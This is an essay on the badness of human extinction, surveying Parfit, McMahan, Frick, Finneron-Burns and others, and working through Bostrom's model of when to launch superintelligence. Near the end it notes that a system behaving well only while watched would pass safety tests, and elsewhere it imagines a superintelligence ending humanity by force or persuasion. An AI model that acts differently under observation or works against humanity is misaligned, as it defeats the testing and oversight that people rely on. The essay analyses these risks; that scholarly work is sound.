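In 1984 Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. If we count only deaths in a population of eight billion, the first difference is 7.92 billion lives and the second is 80 million. Parfit expected most people to think the step from peace to 99% was the greater one. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much greater, because a surviving 1% could rebuild and might have a very long future.

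Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess about other people with 1,251 participants in Britain and 855 in the United States. They wrote "no catastrophe" instead of "peace", left out the nuclear war, and lowered 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Each participant saw one of five versions and ranked the three outcomes. A large majority in nearly every group put no catastrophe first and 100% last. These participants then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

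| Version of the story | Britain: share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people sterile but alive | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

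Parfit predicted that most people would see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills most of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. Schubert and colleagues found that he was right. In the plain version of their question, 19% of Americans chose the step to extinction as the greater difference. That share was not clearly different when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, but the other changes to the scenario raised the share in both the United States and Britain. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. They also asked 71 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause. Of those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, 86% chose the step to extinction even in the plain version.

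Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit. That is weak evidence that he was right, since reflective people can share a mistake. The version with the wonderful future is also hard to interpret, because participants were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. We can't tell whether they were sorry about the people who would never be born or the lost culture.

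Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly about their reasons in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66% and 70% of participants in their American and Chinese surveys said that extinction within a century would be bad, while 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Someone can accept all three reasons without thinking that never being born is bad for anyone.

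### A loss without anyone to lose it

The deprivation account cannot by itself explain why extinction would be bad for the people who would never be born. It compares a person's actual life with the life she would otherwise have had, and someone who never exists has no actual life to compare. Nagel also required the victim of a misfortune to have existed at some time.

The life comparative account appealed to Feldman because it avoids comparing life with non-existence, but that is the only comparison available for people who are never born. On this account, the size of the loss therefore changes abruptly when a life begins. A girl who would have had eighty years at 8 points a year loses 640 points if she dies as soon as she begins to exist, but nobody loses anything if her parents never conceive her.

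One way to extend the account would be to give people who never exist a welfare level of zero. The philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that an imaginary woman, Nora, has zero well-being in a world where she does not exist, because she has no properties there. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that having zero well-being is itself a property, so Nora cannot have it if she has no properties. Bradley faced a similar difficulty about the dead, although Hilda, unlike Nora, once existed. Roberts's proposal would also give the deprivation account far too many victims. Any couple could have conceived countless different children, and each child they did not have would have missed an entire life.

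### Whether existing can be better for someone

A person with a happy life might still say that existing is better for her than never existing. Parfit and Broome both denied this, for a reason that Broome states most fully:

1. Suppose it is better for her to live than never to have lived.
2. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.
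4. So it cannot be better for her to live than never to have lived.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject step 2. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states of affairs and a person, and they assume that a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about. In the actual world the woman exists too, so her living can be better for her than her never having lived. In a world without her, the relation does not hold, so nothing there is worse for her. They suggest that we expect step 2 to be true because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists both times.

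A critic may reply that an outcome can be better for someone only if she has a higher level of welfare in it, and she has no level of welfare if she doesn't exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about one person. The angel would prefer a good life for that person to no life, and no life to a terrible one, without assigning a level of welfare to non-existence. This test helps only if we can explain what it means to prefer something for a person's sake. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge, the test is circular if that just means caring about what is better for her.

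Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that refusing to compare existence with non-existence has worse implications than allowing the comparison. Suppose there are two possible futures. In one, everyone born will have a wonderful life. In the other, a completely different set of people will have hellish lives. People alive now will fare equally well in both. If existence cannot be better or worse for anyone than non-existence, then neither future is better for anybody, and on a person-affecting view the wonderful future is no better than the hellish one. Most philosophers would sooner give up the person-affecting view than accept this conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz keep the view and allow the comparison.

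Their answer to Broome seems to succeed, but it explains less than we might hope about why extinction is bad. If humanity survives, a woman born in 2200 can truly say that it is better for her to exist. If humanity dies out, no such woman exists, so nothing is worse for her and extinction has deprived her of nothing. Their view supports survival only if a benefit can give us a reason to provide it even when withholding it would deprive nobody.

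Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) go further in *On the social and personal value of existence*, arguing that never existing can be worse for a person who would have had a good life. If they are right, the victims of extinction would include people who are never born, but their view requires a way around Broome's step 3.

### Starting to exist and continuing to exist

McMahan argues that we cannot settle how bad death is for people who exist and leave the never-born to a separate theory. He imagines a fetus that has just become conscious and will die painlessly unless a doctor treats it. If she treats it, it will have a few weeks of mild pleasure, then some years that are neither good nor bad, and then months of intense suffering before it dies. The fetus has almost no present stake in avoiding suffering so far in the future, but McMahan thinks the doctor should still let it die.

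Her reason must come from an interest that will exist only if she saves the fetus, which McMahan calls a dependent interest. A child's interest in avoiding a hereditary disease is also dependent when his parents are deciding whether to conceive him. McMahan says the reason not to create someone who would suffer from such a disease is just as strong as the reason not to save the fetus.

If later suffering counts in both cases, we have to ask whether later happiness does too. Many people accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable but no reason to create someone just because her life would be happy. McMahan considers applying the same rule to dependent interests in general. A doctor would then have no reason to save a barely conscious fetus just for the happiness it would have decades later. But this conflicts with what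 McMahan thinks most people would say about the fetus that must suffer for a few weeks before a happy life.

McMahan prefers a weaker asymmetry, on which later benefits give us a reason, but a less powerful one than if someone already had a stake in them. This matters for extinction because if we have some reason to save a newly conscious fetus for the sake of its future life, then we probably have some reason to make sure that new people exist. Someone who accepts the time-relative interest account because it makes very early deaths less serious will find it hard to hold that the never-born count for nothing.

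### What follows if adding good lives is neutral

Someone may still insist that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This seems to imply that extinction would be preferable to survival, because a few of the billions of people born in the future will be miserable. The philosopher Nils Holtug argues that if their misery counts against creating them and the happiness of the rest counts for nothing, it would be better to have no more children.

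Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. People who believe in neutrality have to reject that assumption anyway. They can't say that adding a happy person is exactly as good as not adding her, because then adding her at a welfare level of 5 would be as good as adding her at 6. They have to say instead that the two outcomes can't be ranked, even as equally good. Broome showed that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because combining it with good or bad effects on other people can make the overall result neutral.

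An example adapted from Mogensen shows why this matters for human survival. Afryea already exists, but Beom-seok will exist only if humanity survives.

| Outcome | Afryea's lifetime welfare | Beom-seok's lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | Never exists |
| Survival, with a benefit to Afryea | 6 | 1 |
| Survival, with equal lives | 5 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that survival with equal lives is not better than extinction, since the only difference is that Beom-seok exists. But survival with equal lives is better than survival with a benefit to Afryea, because the same two people exist and they have more welfare, shared equally. So survival with a benefit to Afryea cannot be better than extinction either, because then survival with equal lives, which is better still, would also be better than extinction.

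This result is strange because Afryea gains a point and Beom-seok has a life worth living. Someone who believes in neutrality can therefore resist Holtug's conclusion but may be unable to say that survival is better. She could point to some other benefit of survival, but the neutral lives might cancel that out too.

### Extinction as nothing more than a catastrophe

Some philosophers accept that the never-born give us no reason to prevent extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can appeal only to the last two. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that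 permitted it, and the objection has to come from an individual's own point of view. People who never exist bear no burdens that could ground such an objection.

Émile Torres calls views of this general kind "equivalence views", because they hold that the badness of extinction is equivalent to the badness of going extinct, and that nothing further is bad once everyone is gone. In 2025 Torres compared two ways a superintelligence could end humanity. On equivalence views, if it attacked people with drones or engineered diseases, the suffering and early deaths would make this the worst catastrophe possible. If it instead used sound arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity died out over 120 years, nothing about that would be bad. On what Torres calls "further-loss views", the peaceful ending would still be terrible, because nobody would come afterwards.

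The deprivation account fits an equivalence view well, since it explains why the deaths are bad even if painless. It is also compatible with further-loss views, because it is a theory of what is bad for the person who dies and leaves open whether anything else is bad.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that a contractualist does not have to ignore people who are never born. Finneron-Burns argues that we wrong people only by failing to take their interests into account, but she counts only their interest in avoiding burdens. They object that people also have an interest in receiving benefits. In his last paper, Parfit suggested that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for her than the alternative. One outcome could then be worse than another because it benefits people less, even if nobody in it is worse off.

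Finneron-Burns might answer that if we counted the claims of people who might never exist, everyone we failed to create would have a complaint against us, and almost anything we did would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek propose giving these claims less weight than the claims of people who will exist anyway. That avoids making almost every act wrong, but a contractualist can still ask to whom we would owe the justification if humanity died out. Beard and Kaczmarek say we should consider the person in the outcome where she exists and is glad to be alive. The two sides disagree about whether her reasons still count in the outcome where she doesn't exist, and Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments would not force Finneron-Burns to change her mind.

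Beard and Kaczmarek's reply also applies to Johann Frick, who defends neutrality partly by appealing to what governments do. When officials decide whether to make a road safer, they ignore the descendants of the people they would save. Beard and Kaczmarek think officials do this because they know too little about those descendants. When it is clear how a policy will affect future people, as when genetic research prevents disabilities, we do count the effects on their lives.

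### The arithmetic of the total view

On the total view we need no victim, because an outcome is better if it contains more well-being, whoever has it. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth, keeps a population of eight billion with lives of 80 years, and lasts another million years. The number of people who would live in that time is:

*8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion*

The people who would never be born would together have had 8,000 trillion years of life, 25,000 times the 320 billion life-years that people alive now would lose. The total view counts those 320 billion too, but they make almost no difference to the sum.

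Bostrom's figures from 2003 are much larger, because he assumed that humanity could settle other stars. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If people could instead live as simulations on computers powered by the stars, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

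Bostrom concluded that we should put safety before speed, even though the argument may seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. Someone who cares only about people alive now faces a conflict between speed and safety that the total utilitarian does not.

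These totals depend on how long humanity would otherwise last. Ord's one-in-six estimate for the next hundred years also covers catastrophes that some people would survive. But if the risk of extinction alone were that high in every century, humanity could expect to survive only five or six more centuries. That is about 4,400 billion life-years at the present population, fourteen times what people alive now would lose. Ord thinks a period this dangerous is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either become safer or destroy itself.

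The length of the future matters even more if we follow McMahan and give the never-born less weight. Suppose each year of their lives counts for a thousandth of one of ours. Their loss is still 25 times as great as ours if humanity would otherwise last a million years, but only about 1% of ours if it would last five or six centuries.

The future also has to be good for its loss to be bad. Parfit leaned towards thinking it would be, but he wrote only that our descendants might make it very good. Mogensen notes that some philosophers expect so much suffering, especially among animals, that they doubt extinction would be bad.

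Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, agrees that the never-born lose nothing, but argues that extinction is bad because the history of the world would contain less of what makes life worth living. The history with the earlier extinction would still be better if the last generation gained enough from whatever ended humanity to outweigh that loss. To outweigh the loss of a million-year future, each of the eight billion people now alive would need to gain about a million good years. That is absurd for ordinary lives, but not for the lives Bostrom imagines after a successful transition to advanced technology.

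### Humanity itself, and the need for successors

On the total view, what matters is how many happy lives there are, so it makes no difference whether trillions of people live all at once and then die out or live one generation after another. That is odd even to people who favor large populations. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a different reason for humanity to survive. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacities for language, moral thought, art and science. The proper response to that value is to cherish and preserve humanity, which does not require creating as many people as possible.

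Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that humanity is less like the Great Sphinx, which we can preserve without building another, than like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. Frick can accept this, since we can want a forest to last without wanting it to be as large as possible. It is harder to say exactly what he wants to preserve. Finneron-Burns describes a virus that leaves everyone alive but unable to reason. The species would survive, but what Frick values about it would be gone. And if capacities such as reason are what matter, something other than human beings might have them. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and by that definition a superintelligence that killed everyone might count as a survivor, though the people it killed would still have lost the rest of their lives.

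Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about extinction that concerns people alive now. He asks each reader to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their own death. Much of what we do would then seem pointless. A scientist might give up looking for a cure that will take decades, and a composer might wonder why she should write anything. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes Scheffler's claim that, in this specific sense, the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own. If he is right, we rely on strangers who do not yet exist to make our own activities worthwhile.

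The deprivation account can count this kind of loss, since people who knew they were the last generation would have worse lives than they would otherwise have had. The loss is uncertain, however, because many things people enjoy, such as a meal with friends, do not seem to depend on future generations, and nobody knows how a whole society would react. If extinction came without warning, people would also have no time to become discouraged.

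### An instant, painless end

Suppose everyone dies at the same moment, painlessly and without warning. Finneron-Burns can still object to the deaths, provided death is bad for the people who die. An Epicurean can't, and if she also holds an equivalence view, she has to say that nothing bad has happened.

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart used a similar case against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. He imagined a weapon that could kill all human beings instantly and painlessly, and pointed out that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of using it, since everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little. An Epicurean doesn't have to approve. She can value pleasure as well as the absence of pain, and can think it wrong to use the weapon even if doing so doesn't harm the victims, but she cannot say that it would be a misfortune for anyone it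 killed.

She can still regret the end of humanity if she accepts that an outcome can be bad without being bad for any particular person. On the total view, the world would contain less happiness, including the happiness that the dead would have had. On Frick's view, the world would have lost something worth keeping. Either way, she is left with the odd position that the deaths of eight billion people together would be terrible, but not terrible for any of them.

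### When the same cause would have struck a little later

A deprivationist can say that instant human extinction is a catastrophe for everyone it kills, but she still has to decide what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen points out that this is the same problem as choosing what to compare a single death with. If humanity goes extinct on a certain date, the most similar world in which it doesn't go extinct on that date is probably one where the same cause kills everyone slightly later.

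Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory on Monday and kills everyone. If it had not escaped on Monday, it would have escaped on Tuesday. Compared with dying on Tuesday, each of eight billion people has lost one day, a total of about 22 million life-years instead of 320 billion. The people who would never be born make no difference, since humanity would have ended on Tuesday anyway. The same reasoning would apply to Tuesday and to any other date, so it seems that no extinction could ever be a great tragedy.

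Mogensen borrows his answer from McMahan, who compares the pedestrian's death with a world in which there was no collision. Similarly, we should imagine a world without the cause of extinction, removing it as completely as we can without changing history. In the virus case, the virus never escapes, so people go on living, and so does everyone who comes after them.

This also rules out a world in which the virus kills nearly everyone and civilisation never recovers. The usual definition of existential risk, Bostrom's, includes such permanent collapses as well as extinction. Mogensen points out that his method removes much of the difference between extinction risk and existential risk, because when we imagine that extinction doesn't happen, we also imagine that many of these collapses don't happen.

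That seems right if we want to know how bad an extinction would be. But it could mislead someone deciding what to do, because people can sometimes prevent extinction without preventing the disaster. A shelter that kept a few thousand people alive through a nuclear war would save humanity even though the cities were destroyed. The benefit of building it is the future that the survivors and their descendants could build in a ruined world, which may be worth much less than the future we would have had without the war.

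Some causes of extinction are also too much a part of history to remove when imagining what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen compares climate change with a long illness that shapes many years of a person's life before it kills her. The world had warmed by about 1°C by 2017, and emissions from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure would take it past 1.5°C. If extreme warming killed everyone, a world with no warming would be the wrong comparison, because too much of the past would have to change. Mogensen says it is much harder to decide how much warming would be a reasonable compromise.

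Removing one cause of extinction also doesn't settle what to do about the others. Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone in 2040, and a nuclear war would have done so in 2041. People would have had one more year without the superintelligence, and might have had centuries without either. As with the young man who faced both a bus and an aneurysm, we can say that the superintelligence deprived people of a year and that they suffered a much larger loss overall. A government that could stop only the superintelligence would gain that year and whatever chance it gave to prevent the war.

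## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom starts from the fact that if a superintelligence killed everyone in 2040, most of them would otherwise have died of old age or illness within a few decades. He weighs deaths from an AI disaster against the ordinary deaths that a successful superintelligence might prevent by finding treatments for ageing and disease. He asks how much risk people now alive should accept, and how long they should wait for the risk to fall, if they want to live as long and as well as possible.

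Bostrom's 2003 argument that this way of counting favours speed reappears in *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The 2026 paper, still at version 1.0, quantifies the argument.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should ban advanced AI worldwide. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will eventually die too. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is misleading because people can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but not by refusing to build superintelligence.

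Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. The analogy works well for one person's prospects, but it leaves out the future generations that human extinction would prevent, because a failed operation kills only the patient.

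Bostrom's basic calculation makes the same comparison as the life comparative account, applied to everyone now alive, though he doesn't defend a theory of why death is bad. He compares how many years people can expect to live under each option, and he gives a year of life the same weight whether it comes next year or seven centuries from now. An Epicurean would reject this calculation, and McMahan would give less weight to the distant years.

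The sum does avoid one difficulty about what to compare a death with. The victims of a failed launch would lose about 40 years each compared with no launch, but about 1,400 compared with a successful one. Like the doctor treating Mort, Bostrom only has to compare the futures that someone could bring about, so he doesn't have to decide which figure is the real loss.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the model, the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding the result. He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which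 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Gustafsson and Kosonen's figure of 770 years came from a higher death rate.

Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. People then get 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x*, and otherwise nothing. Launching raises their life expectancy if:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

*x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%*

The break-even risk is about 97%. At that level, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, or 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. Very few people would take this gamble. When a reader objected, Bostrom answered that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level.

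Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the life expectancy of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". A life expectancy of only 200 years would still give a break-even risk of 80%, so the choice matters less than one might expect. The result depends much more on whether superintelligence would stop ageing at all, and whether nearly everyone now alive would get the treatment in time.

The general condition allows for changes in how good life is as well as how long it lasts:

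*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. The death rate after a successful launch is *m₁*, which is 1 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.07%. The quality of a year of life is *q₀* before the launch and *q₁* after it. If quality stays the same, the two *q*s cancel out and the break-even risk is again 97%. If life becomes twice as good, it rises to 98.6%.

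If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good. Even without a cure for ageing, by this calculation, launching can be worthwhile at a risk that most people would find appalling.

The risk *x* in these formulas is the risk that everyone dies. It may be lower than the risk that the AI is misaligned, or pursues goals its makers did not intend, because, as Bostrom points out, a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. He also lets *x* stand for the expected share of people who would die. But on that reading, adding up life-years makes a 10% chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity.

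### How long to wait

The most obvious alternative to launching now or never is to wait until the technology is safer. To model this, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

The best time to launch is when these effects balance. Let *p* be the current risk and *k* the rate at which it falls. Over a short wait, each of the following is a yearly rate:

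- The chance of a successful launch rises by *k × p*.
- People die at the rate *m₀*, and a proportion 1 − *p* of them would have survived an immediate launch. This costs *m₀ × (1 − p)*.
- Those who wait also live through the waiting time. A year of ordinary life is worth 1 ÷ 1,400 of what a successful launch offers, so this adds *m₁*.

Setting the gains equal to the cost gives *k × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p)*, and therefore:

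*p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)*

Life expectancy is greatest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to this level. If the risk is already lower, there is no reason to wait. The rule depends on the current risk, not on the date, so someone who repeats the calculation a year later will get the same launch date.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, to 45% after one year, 40.5% after two, and so on. For a continuous fall of this size, *k* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The launch should then come when the risk is:

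*(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%*

Waiting for the risk of catastrophe to fall from 50% to 18.6% takes ln(0.50 ÷ 0.186) ÷ 0.105, or about 9.4 years. The formula in Bostrom's appendix and his table of waiting times give the same answer. An immediate launch would give people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting raises this to about 910, even though about a fifth of them would die during the wait.

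The waiting times below are Bostrom's. The launch risks in the second column follow from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk is no higher than | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
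| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research makes no progress, waiting is pointless and the break-even risk is again 97%. If it makes very fast progress, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come when progress is slow but still worth waiting for. One figure in Bostrom's full table is wrong. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the wait should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3. A reader found the error by recalculating the figure, and the formula confirms the correction.

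The model also assumes that people die at a constant 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The 2.5% rate fits the roughly 40 years that the average person has left, but most of the deaths will come later, when people who are now young have grown old. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. The rule depends on the death rate at the time of the launch. If that were 1% a year, the best time to launch in the worked case would be after about 17 years instead of nine, when the risk had fallen to about 8%.

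### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

So far every year of life has counted equally. Economists often assume that people have a pure time preference, which means they care less about something good just because it comes later. Bostrom's middle case uses a discount rate of 3% a year, so a year of life counts for half as much if it is 23 years away. The 1,400 years people could expect after a successful launch are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 they can expect now are worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the ratio between the two from 35 to less than 2.

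He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as it is now. This brings the launch forward, because people lose more by waiting. But in the worked case, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching until the risk had fallen to about 34%, which takes three and a half years. However good the future is, people still want the best chance of reaching it, and at 50% the risk is falling fast enough that waiting improves their chances.

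An extra ten years may be worth more to someone who would otherwise have 30 years than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom's model allows for this by valuing *y* discounted, quality-adjusted years at *y* to the power 1 − γ. He sets γ at 0.26, a middle value from studies of how people trade off length of life. Doubling someone's years then makes her future only about 1.67 times as valuable, so she would refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining life and dying now.

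The table adds these changes one at a time. In the last two columns, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom states only the 97% break-even risk, but the others follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
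| Life also becomes twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

A modest discount rate cuts the break-even risk by more than half, so the 97% figure depends heavily on giving full weight to years that are centuries away. The waiting times change much less. Bostrom says that adding discounting rarely produces very long delays, which is true when safety research makes good progress. But if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the 3% discount rate changes the best plan from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait. Making life twice as good changes it back to an immediate launch.

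A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch, depending on how much better life becomes afterward. In the worked case, if life is no better after the launch, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7. An impatient person cares less about living for centuries, which favors waiting, but also wants the better life to start soon, which favors launching earlier.

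### A pause once the system exists

These versions of the model assume that someone could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then drops both assumptions. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once one exists but is not yet widely deployed, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

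In Bostrom's main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 50% on the day the system is ready, it falls to about 35% after 0.3 years and 26% after 1.3 years. The best time to launch is then after 1.3 years if the rate during the five-year period is 5%, or after 4.1 years if it is 10%.

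Pauses of 0.3 and 1.3 years recur in the results because progress slows at those points, which Bostrom chose. His finding that the best pause usually lasts months or a few years therefore follows partly from his assumptions about the windfall, which can't yet be checked because no superintelligence exists.

The windfall is also a reason to reach the pause sooner. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and the risk would start at 50% and fall by 5% a year during that time. If the decision-maker could speed up development as much as she liked, the best plan would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come 3.7 years earlier than if she had neither hurried nor paused. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% if she had let development take its normal course and then paused for the same 1.3 years. If the risk started at 80%,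 hurrying would no longer be worthwhile.

The best pause also depends on the death rate in the meantime. Bostrom calculates that if other medical advances cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system existed, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. He doubts that medicine will improve that quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most people. He thinks the world is more likely to become more dangerous around that time, for instance because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, but would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months for a starting risk of 20%.

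Confidence that a treatment for ageing is coming could justify a longer delay, even before the treatment exists. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. So the case for launching soon depends on superintelligence being by far the fastest way to stop people dying of old age.

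### Testing before launch

Nobody will know the exact risk when deciding whether to launch. In the last version of Bostrom's model, the true risk when the system first exists could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

Before any tests, the average risk is 50%. A test on the first day would lower researchers' estimate to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best launch date therefore depends on the test results. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing.

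This policy does better than the best fixed pause in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4% in each. In one, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. Even with testing, the average risk at launch ranges from 4% to 21% across the scenarios.

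The benefit of testing depends on dangerous systems usually failing the tests. A system that behaved well only while researchers were watching would pass, so passing would be weak evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means that developers should move quickly towards superintelligence and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully, when a short pause would do most good. He also thinks that giving priority to people who are worse off, such as the old and the ill, would generally favour an earlier launch.

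The value of a pause depends largely on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. A government could impose a longer one, though it might exempt military projects and so shift the work to less open groups. A worldwide ban could cover those projects too, but it would need strict enforcement and might never end.

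Bostrom warns that a launch could be postponed endlessly, much as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off. He also worries that computer hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, making progress more sudden and dangerous once it ended. These side effects are possible but unmeasured, and the model includes none of them. He also mentions possible benefits of a pause, such as more money for safety research.

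For such reasons, Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Readers can easily miss this. The newsletter Import AI (2026), for example, headed its summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In the copy of version 1.0 on his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that people now alive can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the copy of the same version on the forum LessWrong he writes only that it is "plausible".

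In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse a standard that counts only existing people. He thinks the standard may be one part of a more plausible view, and he sees value in working out what each part implies before trying to combine them.

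## How the break-even risk changes with the account of death's badness

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% comes from comparing two amounts. If a launch succeeds, people now alive gain an average of 1,360 years, because they can expect 1,400 instead of 40. If it fails, they lose the 40. In general:

*break-even risk = gain from success ÷ (gain from success + loss from failure)*

The break-even risk depends on how much further years of life are worth to the people who would live them, which varies between accounts of why death is bad. The table applies the rule to several accounts. Only the first row is Bostrom's own result. The other rows are illustrations based on his death rates. Their values are in full years of life, except for the desire-based account, where they are in points.

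| How the account counts the future | Value if nobody launches | Value if a launch succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts in full | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Psychological connection fades by 1% a year | 29 | 93 | 69% |
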